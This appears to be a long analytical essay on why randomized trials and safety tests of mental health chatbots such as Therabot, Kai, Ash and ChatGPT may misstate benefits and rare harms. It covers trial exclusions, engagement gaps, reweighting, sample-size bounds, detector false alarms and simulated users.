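Such rules can exclude most ordinary patients. In *Are Subjects in Pharmacological Treatment Trials of Depression Representative of Patients in Routine Clinical Practice?* (2002), Zimmerman, Mattia and Posternak applied the usual entry rules of antidepressant trials to 346 outpatients with major depression. The rules would have excluded 53 because they had a bipolar or psychotic form of the illness, and another 252 because they also had an anxiety or substance use disorder, had too few symptoms or were suicidal. Only 41 people, or 12%, would have qualified. Chatbot trials often accept people who are both anxious and depressed, so they probably exclude a smaller share.

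Once the trial starts, reminders and payment change how much people use the chatbot. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, gave 125 people incentives to use a chatbot for about an hour a week over two weeks. Because the study set that target, it is weak evidence of how long people would choose to chat. Volunteers may also put up with a dull program for four weeks because they know it will end, and researchers who stop measuring then won't see who carries on for a year.

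### Three trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot is Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. It tested Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through ads on Meta's platforms, then randomly gave some of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waitlist.

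Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among the 106 people given Therabot, depression symptoms fell by 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating concerns by 19%. These are changes from the start of the trial, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. Researchers can use the waiting-list group to estimate that recovery and subtract it.

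The trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, excludes people "currently being treated for active suicidality", bipolar disorder and active psychosis. The bipolar exclusion removes most people prone to mania. Read literally, though, the rule would admit someone with suicidal thoughts who was not being treated for them.

Staff also monitored the participants, stepping in 15 times over safety concerns and correcting 13 of the chatbot's responses, according to Heinz and colleagues. The results therefore describe Therabot under human supervision. Participants received daily prompts to use the app and spent an average of 6.18 hours on it over the four weeks, or about 13 minutes a day, more than twice the average in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

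*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the three trials, which took place in Israel in 2025. The trial randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. By the end, anxiety on a scale from 0 to 21 was 2.15 points lower with Kai than on the waiting list and 2.17 points lower than with group therapy. Depression, on a scale from 0 to 27, was 1.99 points lower with Kai than on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

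*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes these students as having mild to moderate distress. The trial excluded anyone with psychosis or acute suicidality and anyone already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Excluding people already in treatment would have removed most of the high-risk chatbot users whom Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed.

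A second paper that appears to cover the same trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), reports assessing 1,032 students and rejecting only 33 for reasons such as severe psychiatric illness or current therapy. Few such students may have applied, in which case the number of rejections understates how selective the trial was. By contrast, *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), which draws on data from 527 users, reports that people who found the therapy chatbot Clare on their own were highly distressed when they started.

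The second paper, which analyzes 977 students, also shows that much of Kai's advantage came from the other groups getting worse. Average anxiety fell from 7.22 to 6.31 with Kai but rose from 7.50 to 8.66 on the waiting list, so the rise accounts for more than half of the difference between the two changes. Anxiety rose by about the same amount in group therapy. Anat Shoshani, who led the research and is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, told Dolan that national stress and regional instability had probably influenced the results. Kai may have protected students from that stress, in which case its advantage might be smaller in calmer circumstances.

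The students also received reminders and course credit, and clinicians reviewed risky conversations. Even so, only 61% were still using Kai in the twelfth week.

The third trial, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), followed 299 US adults who used Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and had no comparison group. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, a fourth holds advisor shares in the company, and the fifth has received a research grant from it. Most of the people who responded to the study's ads on Meta's platforms are missing from the results, although the paper describes the study as a real-world pilot.

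| Step | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | | 1,808 |
| Potentially fraudulent | 563 | 1,245 |
| Declined to take part | 344 | 901 |
| Technical problems | 56 | 845 |
| Did not meet clinical criteria | 546 | 299 |

The "potentially fraudulent" group includes people who already used Ash, failed an attention check or answered "idk" when asked for their main goal. Some were surely bots or cheats. But depression can make it hard to concentrate, so some real users may fail an attention check, and plenty open a chatbot without a goal.

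The clinical criteria required at least moderate depression or anxiety and excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe substance use disorders, or suicidal thoughts that went beyond a general wish to die or end their life, such as thoughts of a method or plan. Participants also had to complete at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results omit anyone who tried Ash once, disliked it and never came back.

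After ten weeks, the average depression score had fallen from 15.5 to 10.2 out of 27. Yet Hull and colleagues classed 57.2% of participants as non-responders, 37.1% as improving and 5.7% as improving rapidly. Large gains among a minority raised the average improvement, so it describes few participants well. Only 159 of the 299 participants answered the ten-week questionnaire, although those who stopped answering had similar earlier scores to those who continued.

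Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the improvement Ash caused. Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement exceeds the usual placebo effect and rate of spontaneous recovery. But those benchmarks come from different people in other studies, and everyone in this study joined with a score above a cutoff, so scores were likely to fall somewhat even without Ash.

The study is more informative about what happens after a program ends, because the researchers kept recording use for a year. During the six-week program, participants sent an average of 82 messages a week. In the second half of the year, the average was 14 and the median was zero. Only 106 people used Ash at all in those months, and they must have averaged about

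14.2 × 299 / 106 ≈ 40

messages a week. A six-week study would have missed both the majority who left and the small group who kept talking to the chatbot for months.

### Use inside and outside trials

Older online therapy programs allow a more direct comparison because some were both tested in trials and open to the public. MoodGYM, an Australian website, teaches cognitive behavioral therapy in five modules and asks about symptoms in each. *A Comparison of Changes in Anxiety and Depression Symptoms of Spontaneous Users* (Christensen, Griffiths and colleagues, 2004) compared 182 trial participants with 19,607 members of the public who had registered on their own.

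At the start, the two groups did not differ significantly in age or sex, and their average depression scores on a nine-item scale were similar, at 5.6 in the trial and 5.4 among the public. However, 66.5% of trial participants completed at least two depression assessments, compared with 15.6% of the public. Among those who completed at least two, symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups.

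This result is reassuring about the people who stay, but it excludes five in six public users. Suppose that everyone who completes two assessments improves by 2 points and everyone else gains nothing. The average gain per person who signs up is then 1.33 points in the trial and 0.31 among the public, even though the program works equally well in both groups for people who stay.

The trial also excluded anyone seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist, and its participants all lived around Canberra, while public users came from more than 62 countries. The comparison did not cover isolation, suicidal thoughts or other vulnerabilities, so the two groups could differ in these even though their averages were similar.

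Trial volunteers used many programs more than the public did. *Is there a trial bias impacting user engagement* (Baumel, Edan and Kane, 2019) compared the use reported in published studies with a web analytics company's data on the same programs. In 11 comparisons where researchers had actively recruited people and assessed them before and after, the median ratio of study use to real-world use was 4.06. In three studies that only observed ordinary users, the ratios were 0.84, 1.05 and 1.27, so the two ways of measuring use roughly agree.

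Baumel and colleagues left out studies that paid people to use a program or had staff remind them to. Recruitment, contact with researchers and questionnaires seem to be enough to raise use several-fold, although volunteers may also be keener to begin with. The gap in use between trial volunteers and people who came after release did not depend on how ill participants were.

Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), in *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found a similar ratio for myCompass, another Australian self-help website. Over seven weeks, 231 trial participants logged in an average of 11.3 times, compared with 3.9 times for 8,391 public users. But the trial average includes 73 people who never registered on the site, while the public average includes only people who did. The 158 trial participants who registered averaged about 16.5 logins, or 4.2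 times the public figure.

These programs resemble online courses, which many people abandon, so the ratio may not apply to ChatGPT. People already have a general-purpose chatbot open for other reasons and don't need to finish a module. A trial might still overstate use by the typical person, but it could understate use by the heaviest users. If harm comes mainly from very long use, a trial with a modest daily target would miss much of that harm.

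### Correcting for a different user mix

Researchers can partly correct for differences between the trial population and the deployed population. They divide people into types, estimate the effect on each type from the trial, and weight each estimate by that type's share among real users:

average effect after release = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …

Here s₁ is the share of real users who belong to type 1, e₁ is the average effect on people of that type, and the shares add up to 1. The same sum with the trial's shares gives the average effect in the trial.

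Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot improves symptoms by 2 points in people with mild problems and worsens them by 4 points in people with severe problems.

| | Effect per person | Share in the trial | Share after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 points better | 95% | 70% |
| Severe | 4 points worse | 5% | 30% |
| Average effect | | 1.7 points better | 0.2 points better |

The chatbot and its effect on each type of person are the same in both columns. Only the mix of users differs, and that difference removes most of the average benefit. If severe cases made up a third of users, the average effect would be zero, and above that share the chatbot would do more harm than good.

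The average effect can also look harmless when many people are getting worse. With 100,000 users after release, 30,000 would each be 4 points worse off, even though the average effect would be slightly positive. Developers should therefore look at the effect on each type of user as well as the average.

The correction can also make a chatbot look better. In the Kai trial, Shoshani and colleagues estimated that the chatbot lowered anxiety by 1.14 points, relative to the waiting list, in students with low loneliness and by 2.92 points in those with high loneliness. If real users were split evenly between these two types, the average benefit would be 2.03 points. If 80% were very lonely, it would be

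0.8 × 2.92 + 0.2 × 1.14 ≈ 2.56

Lonely people seem more likely to turn to chatbots, so Kai's benefit might be larger after release than in the trial. But users after release can differ from trial participants in several ways at once, and lonely students who passed the screening may respond differently from lonely people with psychosis.

### When the correction fails

Researchers can't use reweighting to estimate an effect for a type of person who was not in the trial. They can count a participant's result twice or ten times to represent similar people outside the trial, but if no participant had psychosis, they have no result to count for people who do.

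Suppose the types in a trial improve by 2 points on average, and a type the trial excluded makes up 10% of real users. The average effect after release is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × e = 1.8 + 0.1e

where e is the unknown effect on the excluded type. If those people also improve by 2 points, the average is 2.0. If they get worse by 10 points, it is 0.8. The trial data fit both possibilities equally well, and the average stays positive even in the case where one user in ten is badly harmed.

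If moderately depressed people benefit more than mildly depressed ones in a trial that excluded severely depressed people, researchers can only assume that the excluded group would benefit even more. That assumption is especially weak when the excluded people could be harmed in a different way. A chatbot that readily agrees may comfort someone who feels worthless but strengthen the beliefs of someone who is losing touch with reality.

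The correction can also fail when every type of person is present, because it changes their shares but assumes that each type responds after release as it did in the trial. In the Kai trial, the lonely students spent about 124 minutes a week with the chatbot, versus 61 for the least lonely, and an exploratory analysis linked their larger improvement to this heavier use. Without the trial's reminders, course credit and clinicians reading flagged messages, lonely students might use the chatbot less or benefit less from it.

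The heavier use may not have caused the improvement, because students chose how long to chat, as people did in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

The formula also requires types that researchers can measure both in the trial and among real users. Age is relatively easy to measure, but a developer may have no reliable way to tell which users are hiding their conversations from a therapist or have nobody else to talk to. Each type's share of users can also change after release, as new users arrive and existing ones get better or worse. If the trial includes only a handful of people of one type, the estimate of the effect on them will be very imprecise.

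### Why researchers exclude people at high risk

Safety is the strongest reason to exclude people from trials. Someone with a suicide plan could die if given an untested chatbot or put on a 12-week waiting list. Staff had to step in even with Therabot's screened group. Researchers who turn away someone at immediate risk can also direct that person to emergency care.

Exclusions also make the results easier to interpret. If participants start therapy or change their medication during a trial, their symptoms may improve for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Random assignment balances such changes between the groups on average, but the changes still add noise that can hide a real effect. A narrow group is a reasonable choice for a first test of whether a chatbot can help anyone.

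A trial of a narrow group is also enough if the released product excludes the same people. The public version of myCompass did not let people sign up if they reported severe distress or suicidal thoughts, and sent them to information about immediate support, so its trial and its open service turned away some of the same people. A clinic could likewise offer a chatbot only to patients who met a trial's criteria. ChatGPT and Gemini have no comparable clinical screening, so a trial with strict exclusions provides no estimate for many of the people who use them.

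The safety argument for excluding high-risk people also weakens once a chatbot is on sale. Ash was available in Apple's and Google's app stores, so people turned away from the study might still have used it, and the study would not have recorded any harm they came to. If high-risk people would otherwise use a chatbot unsupervised at home, excluding them from a supervised study may protect the researchers more than the people excluded.

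Hull and colleagues tried to cover part of this gap by giving the model behind Ash written prompts about delusions, mania, suicidal thoughts and other problems. Without its usual safety filters, the model gave acceptable answers in 87.7% of 1,000 attempts. This is evidence about how the model replies to people the study left out, but it can't provide the missing effect in the formula, because nobody with those problems read the replies.

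A planned follow-up study of Therabot for people who use cannabis relaxes one of the usual trial conditions by letting its 15 participants use the chatbot as much or as little as they want for four weeks, according to Veeva's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression*. It still excludes people with current psychosis or a moderate to high risk of suicidal behavior.

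## Why small trials miss rare and serious harm

Even a trial that turns nobody away can miss a serious harm if the harm is rare enough. The Therabot trial enrolled 210 people, while ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A harm that affects one user in a thousand each week would affect about 800,000 ChatGPT users, but a group of 210 people would most likely have no cases that week.

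### How many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis

The best-known estimates of how many users are in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. For 800 million users, that comes to

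0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same two counts. Some users showed both kinds of signs, so adding the counts together would include those users twice.

OpenAI estimated the percentages by writing detailed descriptions of such conversations, asking outside clinicians to check the descriptions, and using a system to flag conversations that matched. The estimates therefore describe what people typed and are not diagnoses. They leave out people who never mention their plans. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so it also leaves out people who hint at a plan.

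OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis that may change materially. The conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot, and the company expects its definitions, methods and users' behavior to change. Outsiders can't check the numbers. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

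OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million in February. If the percentages had stayed the same, that would mean 1.35 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. That update does not report whether the percentages had changed, and neither do OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, and *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra.

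### What zero cases among 210 people can rule out

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a share p of its users. The chance that a trial of n people contains no harmed person is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 210 people, the bound is 3 / 210, or about 1.4%. A trial of that size with no harm would be good evidence against a harm that affects one user in 50, but not against one that affects one in 100. If 1.4% of 800 million people were harmed, that would be over 11 million.

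In practice the bound is often looser. Heinz and colleagues gave Therabot to only 106 of their 210 participants, so the bound is 3 / 106, or 2.8%. The rule also assumes that researchers notice every harm, which is doubtful when participants stop answering questionnaires.

Turned around, the rule shows how many people a trial needs. For a 95% chance of including at least one person with signs of suicidal planning in a given week, it needs about

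3 / 0.0015 = 2,000

people. For signs of psychosis or mania it needs about 4,300. A trial that runs for four weeks could manage with fewer, because different people may be in crisis each week. If nobody were in crisis in more than one of the four weeks, 500 people would be enough to include one case of suicidal planning.

Including such a person is not the same as seeing a harm. If the chatbot harms one in a hundred people with suicidal plans, it harms 0.0015% of all users, and the required number rises to

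3 / 0.000015 = 200,000

Few trials could ever reach that size, although a company might when it releases a product to a small share of its users first.

A single bad outcome also wouldn't show whether the chatbot caused it. Finding that out takes a trial with a comparison group, which needs many more people. If 0.15% of people without the chatbot make a suicide plan during a trial and the chatbot doubles that to 0.30%, the trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation. For an outcome that doubles from 0.0015% to 0.0030%, it would need about 1.6 million in each group.

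Even OpenAI's A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time, can be too small to measure rare harm precisely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that bad replies in sensitive conversations were so rare relative to the size of the tests that the results had "wide error bars". The company gets more precise measurements only after launch, when the new model is already in general use.

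### Why most alarms are false

With enough users, a company can look for rare cases in its records. But it then needs a detector, and rare cases are hard to detect reliably. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, of whom 0.15% show such signs, it would give these results:

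| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| No suicidal planning | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 alarms, or 12%, are correct. This is the same effect as with the PHQ-4, but much stronger because suicidal planning is much rarer than depression. With 800 million users, there would be about 9 million alarms a week, 8 million of them false. No team of people could read them all. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that already can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

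OpenAI's own system must raise fewer false alarms than this, or the company must correct for them, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users could not otherwise produce an estimate of 0.15%. But much smaller error rates still matter. Suppose the 0.15% is simply the share of users whom the system flagged, and the system catches 90% of real cases. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share is about 0.17%. If it wrongly flags one user in a thousand, the true share is

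(0.0015 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0006

or 0.06%, about a third as large. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and accepts some false alarms in order to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't publish either error rate.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations between real users and Ash, which a safety classifier had already screened for suicidal thoughts and self-injury. A second AI system then read every conversation four times. In the first 10,000, it flagged 276 conversations at least once that the classifier had not flagged. Psychologists read those 276 and found no such risk in 231 (84%). For the other 10,000, the researchers passed on only conversations that the second system had flagged at least three times, and 33 of 68 (49%) were false alarms. The stricter rule reduced the share of false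 alarms, but it may also have excluded some real cases.

Detectors also miss people in crisis. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a test in which OpenAI's health product triggered crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report of missed alerts among teenagers. Making a detector more sensitive would also send more families false alarms. A false alarm that only shows the user a hotline number does little damage, but one that messages a parent might stop a teenager from confiding in anyone.

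### Tests on deliberately difficult conversations

Developers can collect difficult conversations, have a model reply to them and grade the replies, rather than wait for rare conversations to occur. OpenAI did this with more than 1,000 conversations in each of three areas, comparing the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October update. The table shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards. The last two columns show how much failures fell on the test, calculated from those scores, and how much OpenAI estimates they fell in ordinary use.

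| | August | October | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two self-harm tests. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

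AI models graded these replies. In a separate comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies and found that the new model gave 39–52% fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o. The experts agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so the right reply is sometimes a matter of opinion.

OpenAI built its tests around cases that its models were getting wrong, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use. The October score for suicide and self-harm therefore does not imply a 9% failure rate in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. heise online's *ChatGPT* similarly applied the 27% and 92% to real users' conversations. There is also no basis for multiplying 9% by 1.2 million to estimate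 that ChatGPT responds badly to 108,000 people a week.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Of 1,000 real conversations about suicidal plans, 950 are straightforward, and the model fails in 1% of them. The other 50 are difficult, and it fails in half. The overall failure rate is

(950 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 3.5%

but a test built only from the difficult conversations would show 50%. The table above also suggests that no fixed conversion exists. On the test, failures fell much faster for psychosis than for suicide, while the estimated fall in ordinary use was the same for both.

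A test score can also be too reassuring, because developers can only test for the kinds of failure they know about. And a reply may meet OpenAI's standards without helping, or fall short of them without doing harm.

The audit of Ash seems to compare tests directly with real use. When Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to Ash 100 times each, it answered directly 11.3% of the time. In 800 real conversations that the second system had flagged, they found three mentions of self-injury (0.38%) after which Ash offered no crisis resources. They conclude that failure rates were far higher on the tests than in real use.

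These two percentages measure different things, though. Ash gave almost no direct answers to the questions clinicians rated as high risk, and a direct answer to a low-risk question is not clearly a failure. The test also ran Ash without its safety classifier. The 0.38% is a share of all 800 flagged conversations, but at least 264 of those were false alarms. Ash could therefore have failed in at most 536, which raises the rate to at least 0.56%. Among the 80 confirmed cases the classifier missed, the rate was 3.8%. The researchers, four of whom work for Slingshot, describe 0.38% as a lower bound because psychologists read only a small part of the conversations.

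Tests and real use can give conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. On self-harm, acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of bad replies tripled. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real users. Real users may rarely trigger the weakness, or the experiment may have been too small to reveal it. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate.

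Outside testers can also run very large simulations. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 conversations that Transluce simulated between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Most models too readily helped with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some recommended support and supplied the harmful material in the same reply. A simulation this large can reveal fairly rare bad replies, but simulated users can't be harmed, so researchers still need to study real people to learn how the replies affect them.

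### Too few people or the wrong people

A trial can miss a risk because it has too few participants or because it excludes the people at risk. The table shows the chance that a trial includes at least one person who shows signs of suicidal planning in a given week, if 0.15% of users do.

| Participants | Trial excludes none of them | Trial excludes nine in ten | Trial excludes all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
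| 210 | 27% | 3% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 20,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 0% |

Recruiting more volunteers solves the problem in the first two columns, although the second requires ten times as many as the first, but it doesn't help in the third. Most therapy chatbot trials that screen out suicidal intent or psychosis fall between the last two columns, depending on how strictly they apply their exclusion rules and how many people hide their symptoms.

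A large trial with strict exclusions can also give false confidence. If 20,000 people took part and none came to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 3 / 20,000, or 0.015%, but only for people like the participants. A trial that excluded people with suicidal plans would record no harm even if the chatbot harmed every such user, which would be 1.2 million people a week.

When researchers apply the 3/n rule to people at risk, n includes only the at-risk participants. A trial of 200,000 ordinary users would include about 300 people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If none of the 300 came to harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm in that group would be 1%. Researchers could learn as much about the group by recruiting 300 such people directly, provided they could keep them safe.

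### Do the numbers only mirror distress in the population?

OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms and distress are "universally present in human societies", so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some in crisis. On this view, the 1.2 million figure might reflect only how many people use ChatGPT.

The available population figures can't confirm this. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* mentions that 23.4% of US adults had a mental illness in the past year, and SAMHSA counted 14.3 million adults with serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Both figures cover US adults over a year, not only those with a plan. OpenAI's estimate covers users worldwide over one week and includes only people who told ChatGPT.

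Converting between the two kinds of figure requires guesses that decide the answer. Suppose that 1% of people plan suicide at some point in a year, that each plan lasts four weeks, and that half of these people mention it to ChatGPT. If users were just like everyone else, the share in a given week would be

0.01 × (4 / 52) × 0.5 ≈ 0.0004

or 0.04%, and OpenAI's 0.15% would be almost four times as high as expected. If each plan lasted 20 weeks, the expected share would be 0.19%, and users would look slightly safer than other people.

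A better comparison would ask random samples of ChatGPT users and non-users the same questions about suicidal plans, in the same week and countries. It couldn't rely on chat records, because non-users have none and people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from anyone else. The raw difference would show whether users are at higher risk than other people. Comparing users and non-users of the same age and sex would show whether factors such as users' youth explain all of that difference. Because suicidal plans are rare, each sample would need many thousands of people. Perlis and colleagues surveyed over 20,000 people, but they compared depressive symptoms, not suicidal plans.

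High counts are also no evidence that AI caused the harm. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users die by suicide each year. That would be 80,000 people, or about 1,500 a week, and many of them would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died. If ChatGPT prevented a tenth of those deaths, 72,000 users would still die by suicide, and reporters and lawyers would still find disturbing conversations in those users' records. The number of people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT could even rise because more people find it helpful.

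Individual cases can still be strong evidence. OpenAI, Google and other companies face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot. A transcript may show that the chatbot supplied a method or discouraged someone from telling their family, but it can't show how often this happens or how many other people a chatbot talked out of an attempt. Large enough A/B tests could show whether one version of a chatbot leads to more suicide attempts than another, but OpenAI's published results count only bad replies.

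## How to test for the people who will actually come

A developer can estimate who the marginal users will be, gather separate evidence about each group, and correct the estimate once people arrive. It can't simply recruit marginal users before release, because most of them don't yet use the product and wouldn't volunteer for a trial. Companies and researchers already use most of the necessary methods, though seldom together.

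### From a forecast to a limit

The developer starts by forecasting the user mix from surveys about similar chatbots. Suppose 5% of adults have had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year, and they are twice as likely as other adults to use a chatbot for support. Their share of users is then

(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.10

or about 10%. If each of them also has twice as many conversations as other users, they account for about 17% of conversations. A test that counts bad replies needs shares of conversations, and a test that measures people's symptoms needs shares of people.

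Surveys describe people who already use chatbots, so the developer should adjust its forecast with data from earlier launches. It could compare accounts opened just before its last price cut or new feature with accounts opened just after. It can also test its forecasting method by using only data from before that change to predict who joined afterward. If the method predicts that 3% of new users would be minors and the actual share was 9%, the next forecast needs a much wider range.

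The developer then compares the forecast with the entry rules of its trials and lists the groups those trials would miss. Some gaps appear only when risks combine. A trial might include teenagers and isolated adults but no isolated teenager with suicidal thoughts.

Each group on the list needs its own test. In the invented example below, a developer compares two versions of a chatbot by the number of seriously bad replies per 1,000 conversations.

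| Group | In a typical trial? | Expected share of conversations | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at low risk | Yes | 80% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Minors | Rarely | 12% | 2 | 2 |
| Severely distressed adults | Sometimes | 6% | 3 | 3 |
| Adults with suicidal plans or psychosis | Rarely | 2% | 30 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Version A has the better weighted average, but only version B passes if the developer also allows no more than 5 bad replies per 1,000 in any group. A wrong forecast also affects version B's average less. If adults with suicidal plans or psychosis account for 5% of conversations instead of 2%, and the share from low-risk adults falls by the same amount, the average rises to 2.3 for version A but only 1.8 for version B.

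Limits for each group require a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 600 conversations per group with no bad replies to be reasonably sure that the rate of bad replies is below 5 per 1,000.

A chatbot could also meet any limit on bad replies by refusing to discuss feelings, so the tests must measure whether people get help. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed high-risk users and found that those who said they received generic or repetitive replies more often also reported more negative outcomes. Unhappy users may be quicker to call a reply generic, but a test that counts every bland reply as safe could still miss a problem.

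After release, the developer measures the mix of users again, perhaps by giving short questionnaires to a random sample. In the example, version B's average would reach 2 only if the highest-risk group grew to 10% of conversations. The developer could decide beforehand to investigate if that group reaches 5%.

### Conversations that clinicians write or grade

Clinicians can write test conversations for any group, including people whom no trial would enroll. Good test sets also include harmless and ambiguous cases. Anthropic divides its written self-harm tests into requests that show clear risk, harmless ones such as questions about suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Research that Varadarajan and colleagues cite found that models responded appropriately to questions at very high and very low levels of suicide risk but departed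 from expert judgment at the levels in between. A test made up only of obvious emergencies would miss that weakness.

The scores are less exact than they look. Two clinicians who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so the 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's graders is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A difference of a few points between two models could depend on who graded the replies. Having several clinicians grade each reply would help.

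Test conversations written by clinicians contain what clinicians expect patients to say. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, nobody has shown that current clinical tests of general-purpose chatbots predict safety or outcomes among real users at high risk.

### Models that did well until people used them

An Oxford study shows how far a model's score on written cases can differ from the results people get with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use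 at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and named a relevant condition more often.

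The models never received some of the necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant details. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Across all conversations, the three models named a relevant condition in 66–73% of cases, well below their score when given all the details.

Participants then failed to use much of the good advice they received. The models named a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' answers included one. So in at least 47% of the conversations where a model made a correct suggestion, the participant's answer didn't include one. The models also suggested wrong conditions, and participants had trouble telling which suggestions were right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described very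 similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues ran the experiment between August and October 2024, and companies have since replaced the models they tested. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages are probably out of date. Participants were also acting out an illness. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a script includes, but may also be frightened or confused. The study covered medical decisions with agreed answers, which conversations about grief don't have. The experiment is still good evidence that developers can't know how well a chatbot helps people until they test it with people.

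### How well simulated patients match real ones

Testing with people is slow, so developers increasingly use a second AI model to play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment this way, with 300 simulated conversations.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
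| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

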